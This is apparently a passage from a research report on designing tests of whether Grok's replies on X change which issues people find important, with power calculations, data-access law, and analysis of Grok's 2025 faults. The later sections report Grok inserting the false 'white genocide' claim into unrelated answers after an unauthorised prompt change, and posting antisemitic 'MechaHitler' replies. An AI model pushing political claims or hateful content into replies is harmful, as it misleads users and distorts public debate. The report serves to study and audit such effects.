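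Feedback can also make an effect last longer, as happened with X's ranked feed, according to Nature Asia (2026). If a Grok answer led someone to follow an account that writes about immigration, that account would keep the topic in their feed. If the effect did not fade over the month, persistence would rise from 9.6 days to 30 and the estimate would roughly triple. One sentence in a reply will rarely lead anyone to follow an account, but much of the effect that remained months later could come from the few people who did.

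## Designing a test that could detect the effect

Under the working values, if a bot mentions immigration in one more of every hundred replies, about 2 more people per million will name immigration as an important problem after a month. No survey could detect a change that small, but a study can still rule out larger ones. The size of the changes it can rule out depends on its smallest detectable effect, which is the smallest true change it would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%.

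### Opinion surveys

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people for the country's most important problem, then asks another 1,000 a month later, and about 10% name immigration. Because of chance in who gets interviewed, each share has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, and the difference between the two has one of 1.34 points. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or 2.6 points. A true change of exactly 2.6 points would pass that mark only half the time, since estimates fall above and below the truth about equally often. To pass it 80% of the time, the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. With p as the share who name the topic and n as the number of people in each wave,

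smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

If 10% of people name immigration as important and each poll surveys 1,000 people, the smallest change a pollster can reliably detect between two polls is 3.8 points. If the share really rose from 10% to 12%, the pollster would miss it about two times in three. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many people, so small effects quickly become too expensive to detect.

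| Change to detect | People needed per wave |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 56,000 |
| 0.3 points (one-day fault, one point per view, 50 million users) | 157,000 |
| 0.03 points (ordinary month, one point per view, 302 million users) | 16 million |
| 0.0002 points (ordinary month, working values) | 390 billion |

The last figure is almost fifty times the number of people alive.

Interviewing the same people twice helps because their settled opinions cancel out when their answers are compared. If the two answers correlate at 0.6, the detection limit for 1,000 people falls from 3.8 to 2.4 points. However, the first interview may itself make people pay more attention to the topic.

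Even a huge survey could not easily show what caused a change. If a border crisis breaks out between the waves, concern about immigration will rise whatever the bot does. The pollster could also survey people who don't use X and subtract the change in their concern from the change among X users, but with 1,000 people in each of the four groups, the detection limit rises to 5.3 points. X users may also react more strongly to the crisis than other people do, and the pollster would then mistake that difference for an effect of the bot.

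### Lagged time series

Researchers with daily counts often look at timing instead. The economist Clive Granger proposed the standard test in 1969. It asks whether the past of one series helps predict another series better than that second series' own past does. If P is the number of people's posts about immigration on day t and B is the number of bot replies that mention it, the researcher fits

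P(t) = a + b₁P(t − 1) + b₂P(t − 2) + … + c₁B(t − 1) + c₂B(t − 2) + … + error

and tests whether all the c coefficients are zero. If they aren't, the bot's replies "Granger-cause" the posts. The study of suspected bots in Ohio used a test of this kind.

A Granger causality test can indicate that a bot influences people when it doesn't, because users ask bots about what is already in the news. Suppose news about immigration arrives unpredictably, users ask the bot about it one day later, and most people post about it after two days. Even if the bot influences nobody, its replies on Tuesday will predict people's posts on Wednesday, because both follow Monday's news. The test would find strong Granger causality, even though removing the bot would not change what people post.

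In this example, adding news coverage to the equation doesn't help because the bot's replies exactly copy the previous day's news, which makes their effects impossible to separate. In real data the match would be less exact, but the researcher would still have to measure everything people were reacting to, including television and private conversations.

A common check tests whether tomorrow's bot replies "predict" today's posts. If they do, the bot is probably following the public or both are following something else. But the invented bot would pass this check, because its replies always come before the posts.

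The test can also miss a real effect. Grok usually answers within three minutes, and people who respond to an answer may do so within the hour. In daily data, that effect appears as a same-day correlation, which the lagged terms leave out. Hourly data would capture more of the effect but wouldn't remove the news as a common cause. Removing it requires cases where the bot raises a topic for reasons unrelated to the news, as it does in some malfunctions or when an experimenter picks the topic at random.

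### Controlled feeds

A researcher can run a randomized test without the platform's help by building a simulated feed and randomly assigning volunteers to threads with no mention, a neutral mention or a slanted mention of the topic. Everyone in a group gets the same text, and the researcher can check that they scrolled to it. Volunteers can also rate the topic's importance on a 100-point scale before and after reading the threads, which detects changes too small to alter which problem someone names first.

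Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.8. The experiment would still need about 350,000 people per group to detect the working value of 0.1 points for one mention. Showing each person twenty mentions greatly reduces the number needed. If every mention adds the same amount, the total effect is 2 points and about 880 people per group are enough. If the response is logarithmic, the total effect is 0.44 points and the experiment needs about 18,000 per group.

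This design is less realistic. Paid volunteers may read four out of five replies while ordinary users read one out of five, which would make the estimated effect per view four times too large. Participants who see twenty mentions of immigration in one sitting may also guess the study's purpose. Researchers can check for these problems by timing how long each reply stays on screen and by asking participants at the end what they thought the study was about. If only those who guessed correctly changed their ratings, researchers can conclude little about X from the result.

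A browser extension that hides Grok's replies in volunteers' own feeds would be more realistic, but it would miss the phone app, and most people use X on phones. Real feeds are also noisier. The feed experiment by Gauthier and colleagues changed the entire feed and found an effect of 4.7 points on issue priorities, but its confidence interval implies a smallest detectable effect of about 5.7 points.

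### Hiding replies from a random group

Only the platform can run the large version of this test. The platform would hide the bot's replies from a random group of users for a month, leave them visible to a comparison group, and ask both groups the same survey question. The user posts that prompt the bot should stay visible to everyone, because hiding them would also remove the users' contribution to the mix of topics.

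With 100,000 completed surveys per group and a topic named by 10% of respondents, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.4 percentage points. At a 2% response rate, the platform has to invite 5 million users per group. A difference in response rates between the groups would be a warning that hiding the replies might have changed who answers as well as what they say.

Most of those 200,000 people would never have seen the added topic, so their answers mostly add noise. The platform can avoid this by recording each time it hides a reply about immigration that it would otherwise have shown, then surveying only people who saw such a reply or would have seen one. With an effect of one point per view, the number of people needed per group falls from 16 million to about 14,000. The survey should follow the first time a reply is shown or would have been shown, because hiding a reply can change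 what someone reads next.

Even this version would need 35 million people per group to detect the working value of 0.02 points per view, and only about 9 million people would see the added topic in the ordinary month. With 100,000 people per group, it could just detect the high estimate for a plain mention, which is 0.4 points per view (1 point per reader, with two in five views leading to a reading). A null result would rule out most larger effects. An explicit agenda cue with an effect near the high end of its range would be easy to detect.

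#### When the groups influence each other

People from whom the bot's replies are hidden can still read posts by people who saw those replies. Suppose the bot raises the share of people naming immigration from 10% to 11% among those who see its replies, and their posts then raise the share from 10% to 10.4% in the hidden group. Comparing the two groups would give an effect of 0.6 points, although the bot added 1 point in the first group and 0.4 in the second.

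To test whether the topic spreads from users who see the bot's replies to users who don't, the platform could hide the replies from 10% of users in some communities and from 90% in others. If users who can't see the replies name immigration as an important issue more often in the 10% communities than in the 90% communities, the topic is spreading. The platform could then switch the bot off for whole communities, but the estimate would be much less precise. People in the same community tend to think alike, and even with a correlation of only 0.01 between their answers, 100,000 people in 100 communities provide about as much information as 9,100 independent people. The smallest detectable effect rises from 0.4 to 1.2 points.

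### Randomising topics and dates

A trial that withholds whole replies can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the wording or of getting an answer at all. To isolate the topic's effect, the platform has to keep the reply and vary what it mentions. Many replies allow this. A reply about rents could illustrate rising demand with immigration or with people moving to cities for work, and both examples might be accurate and relevant. The software would choose one example at random and insert a sentence about it, with both versions of the sentence similar in length and tone. The users' questions and the rest of the replies would be the same on average, so any difference would come from the topic.

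The platform should randomly assign a version to each thread, not to each reply, because readers of a viral post may see dozens of the bot's answers below it. It could then survey people who read each version, or count how often later posts in the thread take up the topic. A researcher could run the same test with their own bot, though a new account would have fewer readers and none of Grok's reputation.

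Thread-by-thread assignment misses effects that spread across the platform. To detect those, the bot could favour one set of examples in randomly chosen weeks, just as the outlets that worked with King and colleagues published their articles in randomly chosen weeks. The team counted each experiment as only one observation, even if it reached millions of people, so they didn't treat the six days after publication as six independent results. They also chose weeks without big scheduled news, so the finding applies to quiet weeks, when effects may be smaller.

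King and colleagues could compare consecutive weeks because their trial runs suggested that an article's effect on posting lasted about three days. A change in perceived importance might fade more slowly. If it halves every week, half of the effect remains at the end of the following week, which badly distorts the comparison. After four weeks only a sixteenth remains, but the news will have changed more by then.

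Unlike a group of small newspapers, a bot can run many of these experiments at once. Suppose the number of posts about a topic typically differs by 20% between paired weeks. With 35 pairs, the smallest detectable change is about 9.5%. A bot that randomised 100 topics independently, without gaps, would produce 2,600 pairs in a year and could detect an average change of about 1.1%. The real limit would be somewhat higher because one big news story can draw attention away from all the other topics.

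In a test of a reply bot, post counts are only a proxy for perceived importance, though they are easy to collect and cover everyone. King and colleagues note earlier research finding that social media posts could predict opinion as measured by surveys, but they were studying public expression itself, so posts were the outcome they wanted to explain. A rise that consists mostly of replies to the bot, or comes from a few very active accounts, suggests that post counts are not tracking perceived importance. Sorting posts as King and colleagues did, into those for a position, against it, neutral and off-topic, also helps. If a neutral mention by the bot raises only the posts on one side, readers may have taken it as an argument. The surest check is to survey some of the same users and see whether perceived importance rises along with posting.

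### Many topics and drifting labels

Testing twenty topics at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average, even if the bot has no effect. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by twenty and accept only results below 0.25%, but this raises the smallest change that two waves of 1,000 people can reliably detect from 3.8 to 5.2 points. Naming one or two main topics in advance raises that threshold less. Researchers can also include topics the bot never mentioned. If those appear to change as often as the others, something other than the bot's mentions is producing the results.

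A topic's measured share can change while public attention stays the same. In the earlier example, a model that found 80% of immigration posts and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest measured a true share of 10% as 8.9%. If its developer updates it halfway through the study and it now finds 85%, the measured share rises to 9.4%, even though the true share is still 10%. New slang can lower the measured share if an unchanged model misses posts that use it.

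To detect drift in the model's labels, researchers can have it relabel the same set of old posts every month. Any change in the labels must come from the model. Old posts can't show whether the model mislabels new slang, so researchers also need to hand-label some recent posts. Random assignment protects against much of the problem because both groups' posts pass through the same model. It doesn't help if people who read the bot's replies copy its vocabulary and the model recognises that vocabulary more easily.

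### What outsiders can get in late 2026

Outsiders can collect enough text to measure which topics Grok adds. X sells access to its data by the item and caps customers at 3 million post reads a month unless they negotiate an enterprise contract for more. A complete exchange takes up to four reads (the root post, the post above the prompt, the prompt and the reply), so the cap allows at least 750,000 exchanges a month, or about 12% of Grok's English replies at the 2025 rate. For universities, price is a bigger obstacle than the cap. X ended its free research access in 2023, as *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts.

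Anyone can read the published system prompts for free, but nobody outside the company can confirm that they match the ones in use. Neither source shows who saw which reply.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two legal routes to more data. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on a platform, and Article 40(4) covers internal data but requires approval from a national regulator. Both are limited to research on "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections and public debate. Research on a bot's effect on the public agenda has a fair claim to qualify. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that the European Commission reads the term broadly and accepts research on how people use a platform as well as on its design.

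#### The case against X

X has been slow to provide even public data. Twitter's free programme let thousands of academics retrieve 10 million posts a month. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) records that under the new law X offered a tenth of that, usually for about six months, and admitted only 12 researchers between August 2023 and May 2024. Marsh and Seiling give the acceptance rate in May 2024 as 4.7%. The decision also notes that X's data interface didn't let researchers test how particular actions change a user's timeline. They would need such tests to find out whether a Grok reply makes the whole thread rank higher in timelines.

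The Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researcher access. A US congressional committee first made the decision's text public in January 2026, when it released a redacted copy. MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026) reports the official publication in May.

In July 2026, the European Commission accepted an action plan in which X promises to give eligible researchers free access, process applications faster and stop forbidding them by contract to scrape (automatically collect) public pages. X has six months to do this, until mid-January 2027, and an outside audit will follow (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, partly because of its audit measures. X is still fighting the fine, and the US government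 will join the attempt to overturn it, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

Researchers who get access to platform data may still receive an incomplete set. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes an audit of Meta's and TikTok's research interfaces. The auditors used test accounts to record what the platforms displayed during two election campaigns, then tried to retrieve the same posts through the official channels. Minimum follower counts alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and political posts disappeared at roughly twice that rate.

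A follower threshold would be especially harmful for studying Grok, because half of the people who call it have 184 followers or fewer. The interface would include the viral root posts but omit many of the prompts, and researchers can't tell what the bot added without the prompts. X's plan doesn't rule out such a threshold. Test accounts like Bekavac and Palmieri's could check for one and record how far down the page Grok's answers appear.

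#### Internal data

Platforms' internal data comes much closer to what a test needs. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of data that researchers can request, including what individual users were shown, the data behind recommendations and logs of changes to moderation systems. It also lists the results of A/B tests, in which a platform gives random groups of users different versions of a feature. If X has ever hidden Grok's replies from some users to see how those users behave, the results could be covered.

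Regulators had approved no applications through this route by mid-September 2026, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Most applications go to the Irish regulator, since most large platforms have their EU base in Ireland. The law firm Matheson describes a process with an initial assessment, a full assessment, a formal request to the platform, and possible objections and mediation. Researchers who want to study next month's news might not get the data until long after that news has passed.

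The regulation says that platforms should publish catalogues of their data, especially data on the risks identified in their annual risk reports. But Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, so a catalogue based on them could omit it. Researchers may request data that isn't in the catalogue, but they would have to guess what exists. Vergnolle argues that Grok is part of X's service or a related system and should have been included in the reports. The Commission's investigation, prompted by Grok's sexualised images of real people, was still open in early December 2026 and could settle whether X had to include it.

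The other gap is that researchers can request data but can't order an experiment. Under the regulation, a platform may be able to object to a request on the ground that the data doesn't exist. If X has never run a withholding trial, it can answer that it has no results to share.

### What a platform would have to disclose

An outside check of the whole estimate would need five kinds of information.

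| Disclosure | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Every public call to the bot, answered or not, with the surrounding thread | Added topic share and selective answering |
| How many people saw a topic in the bot's replies once, twice and so on, and for how long | Exposure, repetition and reading |
| A dated log of system prompts and model versions | Whether a new instruction brought in a topic |
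| Tests of how the bot's replies change a thread's ranking | Amplification |
| Full results of any withholding or topic trial, including null results | The effect itself |

Outsiders can already assemble much of the first item themselves. The last item would be the most useful, because the effect per reader accounts for nearly half of the estimate's uncertainty, but it is also the easiest to present selectively. A company that ran ten trials could publish only the one that found no effect, or survey people about a topic the bot rarely mentions. To prevent this, an outside body could register the question and the main topics before the trial begins, randomly assign participants to groups, and receive the raw answers.

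The log of prompts needs protection too. Whenever the platform changes a prompt, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the new text that would change if even one word did. It could keep the text private for a few weeks and then release it. Anyone could recalculate the code to confirm that the company hadn't rewritten the prompt since publishing the hash. An auditor would still have to check that the software used that prompt.

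### Privacy and ethical objections

X told the Commission that even public posts can reveal sensitive information, for example when users have since deleted them, and that someone posing as a researcher could pass data to a business or a hostile government. Bekavac and Palmieri reply that X sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. That is a good answer for public posts but not for viewing histories. X has not sold those in that way, and they can show that someone reads about a disease or a banned political party without posting about it.

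Most of the estimate can be made without individual histories. A table showing how many people saw immigration in Grok's replies zero, one, two or more times, with any very small groups merged by the platform, would be enough to calculate exposure and repetition. Linking what people saw to their survey answers requires personal records. For that, the regulation allows researchers to work inside a secure system that the data never leave.

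A trial could harm users who may not know they are in it. Hiding Grok's replies would hide its fact-checks, and in the experiment by Renault and colleagues, AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate. Some people who couldn't see the replies would therefore go on believing a rumour they would otherwise have doubted. The platform could reduce this harm by hiding only replies that aren't fact-checks, but then the trial wouldn't measure how fact-checks affect which topics seem important.

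Randomising examples avoids withholding information but means deliberately trying to change what people worry about. For a topic such as immigration, that would be hard to defend during an election campaign, even if the sentences were accurate and the effect was too small for anyone to notice. Platforms already run A/B tests constantly, and every system prompt influences the choice of topics without anyone's consent, but that is a better argument for telling users about the existing tests than for adding a secret one. The researchers could ask for volunteers, avoid election periods and use less divisive topics, such as public transport or water quality. They would then have to show that the result also applies to immigration, which most people have already heard about hundreds of times.

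## What the Grok faults and shutdowns of 2025 can and cannot show

Grok's output changed abruptly for everyone on X twice in 2025. On 14 May, the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. On 8 July, xAI switched it off after it had praised Hitler. Researchers outside X can't make the company hide Grok's replies from a random group of users, but they could treat the first event as a test of adding a topic and the second as a test of removing the bot. Both are poor tests, mainly because the faults became news.

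### The fault of 14 May

"White genocide" is the false claim of a systematic campaign to kill white people, in this case white farmers in South Africa. For several hours that Wednesday, people who tagged Grok about other subjects got answers about this claim. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions questions about HBO Max's name change, cuts to the health programme Medicaid and a baseball player's salary. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. Grok supplied them, then discussed attacks on white farmers.

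The replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI took more than a day to explain. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". It did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to have a team monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

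xAI had given a similar explanation in February. According to Fortune (2025), X users noticed that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed a new employee. That instruction removed a subject instead of adding one, so users might never have noticed it from the answers alone. It also came before 7 March 2025, when Grok began answering in public threads.

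### How many replies?

Nobody seems to have published a proper count of the May replies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072* collects 22 press reports. Among them, TechCrunch wrote of "dozens" of replies, while Ars Technica described Grok ignoring requests "en masse". The difference matters because, at the autumn 2025 average of 147 views per reply, 50 replies would have had about 7,000 views and 5,000 replies about 735,000.

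Bobek and colleagues dropped every exchange with a missing post, so searching their dataset for the topic would miss the deleted replies. The dataset averages 85 exchanges an hour, and a six-hour fault should otherwise appear in about 500 of them. *@GrokSet* at least flags threads with missing posts, so researchers could check whether threads from 14 May have more gaps than threads from the days around it.

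Unanswered calls offer another way to count the replies that mentioned South Africa, because a user's post calling Grok usually stays up after Grok's answer disappears. Suppose 10,000 calls from the hours of the fault are still visible. If only 55% of them have an answer, compared with 62% of calls from the same hours on nearby days, about 700 answers are missing. Adding the surviving replies that mention South Africa would give a rough total. The method fails if Grok was also answering fewer calls that day for technical reasons, and it counts deleted replies on any subject.

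### Before-and-after analysis

With a count of people's posts for each day, a researcher can ask whether posts about South Africa jumped when the fault began. The standard method is an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened:

posts on day t = a + b × t + c × After + d × days since the event + error

The variable "After" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, and "days since the event" stays at 0 until the event. The term b is the existing trend, c is the sudden jump and d is the change in the trend afterwards.

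*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) applies this model to a campaign of warnings on the dark web. The odds that a warning appeared were 8% lower when the campaign began than the earlier trend predicted, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 25% lower to 13% higher. The study therefore found no clear immediate change, though it couldn't rule out a moderate one. In a comparison reported by Indicator, Zhou and Hou apply the same logic to Community Notes before and after Grok's launch.

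A trend alone can't account for other events that happen at the same time as the fault. A comparison series helps if those events affect it too and the fault doesn't. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) used this approach to study X's move to private likes in June 2024. It compared likes on posts by actors, gamers and singers with likes on posts by politicians, extremists and other accounts that people might be embarrassed to endorse. Likes for the two groups hardly diverged, which suggests that the change had little effect on what people liked.

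For the May fault, the comparison topic could be US refugee policy in general. The numbers in this invented example are average posts per day by people, excluding Grok's replies.

| Topic | Week before the fault | Week from 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| US refugee policy | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| South Africa | 20,000 | 50,000 |

Posts about refugee policy rose by half. If posts about South Africa had risen by the same proportion, there would have been 30,000 a day, so the excess is 20,000 a day. This calculation attributes the whole excess to the fault, including any posts prompted by other things that drew attention to South Africa but not to refugee policy.

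### What else happened that month

| Date in May 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 12 | The United States welcomes 59 white South Africans as refugees |
| Tuesday 13 | Musk shares a video of crosses said to represent murdered white farmers |
| Wednesday 14 | Grok's fault begins, and the replies stop within hours |
| Thursday 15 | xAI publishes its explanation in the evening |
| Wednesday 21 | Trump confronts South Africa's president at the White House with videos about the same claim |

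The fault came two days after the refugees arrived and one day after Musk's post, so posts about South Africa were probably already rising. Two days are too few to establish that new trend. Musk made several more claims about violence against white South Africans just after the fault, according to Platformer. Comparing X with another platform, such as Bluesky, would remove much of the effect of the refugee news but not the effect of Musk's posts, which his followers saw on X.

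Whoever changed the prompt may also have been reacting to the same news. If so, the timing of the fault was not random, and the news is a common cause, as it is in lagged time series.

*Triggered* (2026), a study of how violent events affect extremist forums, had the same difficulty. It estimated that a shooting in Oakland on 29 May 2020 increased the number of people posting on the white supremacist forum Stormfront by 41%. But the shooting came four days after the murder of George Floyd, and the paper warns that a method based only on dates can't separate the effects of the two events. The researchers also applied the method to invented events dated three weeks before the real ones. It found an effect at the usual 95% level for about 20% of them, instead of the expected 5%. Any analysis of the Grok fault should include the same check, using dates on which nothing happened.

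### When the bot becomes the topic

Press coverage probably brought the subject to far more people than the replies did. If each of the 22 reports in the database had 50,000 readers, they had 1.1 million in total, 1.5 times the views of 5,000 replies. Every report was about the fault, whereas a reply might mention South Africa only after answering the user's question. These readership figures are guesses, but there would have to be a very large number of replies to reach as many people.

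Whether to count the news coverage as part of the effect depends on the question. A regulator studying how a fault affects public debate should include it, because the fault caused it. A researcher estimating the effect per exposure to a reply has to leave it out. So does anyone estimating the effect of an ordinary month, because newspapers will not report a small change, such as Grok mentioning immigration in one more reply out of every hundred.

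Sorting posts by what they mention is a useful first step. Suppose that, of the 20,000 extra posts a day in the example, 15,000 name Grok or xAI and 5,000 discuss South Africa without mentioning the bot. Most of the 15,000 are probably about the malfunctioning chatbot, though a few may also express concern about South Africa. The 5,000 are closer to what agenda-setting research means by attention to an issue, but some will still come from people who read about the fault in the news.

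Researchers could avoid much of the press coverage by looking only at the hours before the first reports. They could compare threads where Grok brought up South Africa with threads where it answered normally in the same hour, and count how often people went on to discuss the country. This works only if Grok brought up South Africa in threads at random. Even then, many of the follow-up posts would be from people asking Grok what it was talking about. The starting time is also uncertain by an hour, because xAI gave it in Pacific standard time when California was on daylight time.

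The wording of the replies is a further problem. Grok called the claim "highly debated" and referred to murder rates, and *The Guardian* reported that it told some users its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide as real. These slanted mentions were also so out of place that readers had good reason to treat them as a glitch rather than as a sign that the subject was important. A subtler fault, in which Grok mentioned South Africa only under posts about crime or farming, might influence readers more and attract no press coverage. It would give researchers a cleaner test, but they would have to discover that it had happened.

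### The fault and shutdown of July

Grok's second major fault began at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July. xAI later said that an update to the software around the model had added outdated instructions to the bot's prompt. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 PM that day, about 16 hours after the fault began.

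The stray instructions matter here because two of them together effectively ordered Grok to add topics to threads, whether about football or politics. One was that it "must mention" any news, backstory or world event related to a post, and the other was not to repeat information that was already there. Based on its own tests, xAI attributed the antisemitism to other instructions, such as one about not being afraid to offend people, and to the one against repetition, which also instructed the bot to reply "just like a human".

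Researchers could compare how often Grok added a subject on 8 July with how often it did so during the same hours a week earlier. This would show how strongly an instruction can change the added topic share, but not how readers interpreted the replies. *@GrokSet* is a weak source for this comparison because it halved its sampling in July to about 150 conversations every six hours, or about 400 for the whole fault. If Grok normally adds a subject in 20% of replies, researchers using a sample of that size could reliably detect only a rise of at least about 6 percentage points.

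Deleted posts also limit what the data can show. On the evening of 8 July, xAI said it was removing inappropriate posts (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). The toxicity filter in *@GrokSet* labelled none of Grok's replies as an identity attack, even though the dataset covers the day of the antisemitic posts. The filter may have missed some, but the paper warns that moderators may have removed the worst replies before the team collected them.

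The added topic share can also mislead during a scandal, because users who know that Grok will talk about Hitler may mention Hitler in their prompts. Researchers would have to look at the earliest replies, posted before users noticed the behavior, to see which topics the bot introduced itself.

### Why a shutdown is a better experiment in principle

A shutdown stops the bot's replies on every topic at once, but users can still tag it. It resembles the withholding trial that only a platform can run, except that it has no comparison group at the same time. It also has an exact start: Grok usually answers within three minutes, so most people who tagged it just before 3:10 PM on 8 July should have received a reply, and most who tagged it at 3:15 PM should not have.

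Suppose researchers collect threads in which someone called Grok in the two hours before the shutdown or the two hours after it. They then check whether people went on to discuss a subject that nobody had raised before the call. If this happened in 18.1% of the earlier threads and 15.0% of the later ones, the difference is 3.1 percentage points. Only 62% of calls normally get an answer, so the effect of one answer is

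3.1 / 0.62 = 5 percentage points

The same threads would show whether Grok's answers prolong conversations or end them, which existing studies have not settled. Researchers could also check whether people requested more Community Notes while they couldn't ask Grok. Each of these differences should have disappeared when Grok came back, and a change that reversed then would be much harder to attribute to the news.

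The July shutdown falls short of this because its cause also changed other conditions. Grok was running on faulty instructions just before 3:13 PM, so the comparison is between a faulty Grok and no Grok. xAI attributed the shutdown to "increased abusive usage", so the people calling the bot that afternoon were unusual. Many of the threads after the shutdown were presumably about Grok. Using the previous afternoon as the baseline avoids the faulty answers but brings in a different day's news.

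The bot's return does not isolate its effect any better. Text replies were still off on Wednesday 9 July, when JNS reported that Grok was responding only with images, and xAI's statement gives no time for their return. xAI also launched a new model, Grok 4, that night and said it had rebuilt the bot's software. Differences between the week before and the week after could come from any of these changes.

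The fault even affected later answers, because Grok drew on what people had written about the fault. Willison noted on 15 July that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web, found the viral jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave undesirable answers based on them. xAI had to add an instruction not to trust what others wrote about the bot's identity.

A shutdown of a day or two is also too short to reveal much about people's priorities. If the effect of a mention halves every week, a two-day shutdown removes only 18% of the effect that a steady stream of mentions has built up. Old replies also remain visible while the bot is off. A survey that found no change in July would therefore provide almost no evidence about the size of the topic effect, even with millions of respondents.

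### Did xAI keep its promises?

xAI kept its promise to publish prompts only in part. It put them on GitHub in May, and it published later corrections there too. But the line about offending people had never been in the public copy, which Willison argued should update automatically whenever xAI changed the live prompt.

The gap misled people about the cause. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI had added a published instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and Czopek (2025) linked the antisemitic posts to it. Willison also suspected it at first. By xAI's account, the harmful change was a different one, made late on 7 July. A before-and-after study based on the public record would have dated the start of the fault a day or more too early.

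xAI's promise of tighter review did not prevent the July fault. The company says it tests changes before release, yet the outdated instructions reached the live bot, and xAI responded by promising further checks. It had also promised a team to monitor the bot around the clock. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but it didn't disable the bot until 3:13 PM, at least three hours later. Someone was evidently watching by that morning, but outsiders can't tell whether the promised team existed or what it was able to do.

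### Other dates that researchers could use

No published study seems to have used either fault to estimate an effect on topics. Bobek and colleagues' sample covers the first fault, while *@GrokSet* and the fact-check requests that Renault and colleagues collected cover both. Much of the surviving text is therefore available.

Later interruptions have similar weaknesses. X suspended the Grok account on 11 August 2025 after Grok accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. AFP's *Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reports that nobody gave an official reason and that Grok offered conflicting ones. The suspension was short, and it drew attention to both Grok and Gaza. The restrictions of January 2026 applied to images and left text answers in place.

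Planned changes are more promising because their timing doesn't depend on a scandal over one topic. One is Grok's launch in threads on 7 March 2025, which Zhou and Hou have used to study Community Notes. Renault and colleagues also observed fewer proposed notes after Grok arrived, but caution that their data don't show Grok was the cause. A similar study of topics would need posts from before March 2025 and would have to account for people adopting the bot gradually.

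The paywall of 12 March 2026 may be better still. It cut off free users overnight, so some subjects should have lost many more answers than others. Suppose subscribers had made 60% of the calls in cryptocurrency threads but only 10% in football threads. If Grok's answers had been bringing outside subjects into conversations, football threads should have strayed from football less often after the paywall, and cryptocurrency threads should have changed less.

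This comparison would still need several subjects and several weeks on each side, because one big match could change what football fans talk about. It would also have to rely on what people posted, because nobody can go back to March 2026 and survey them about which problems seemed important.
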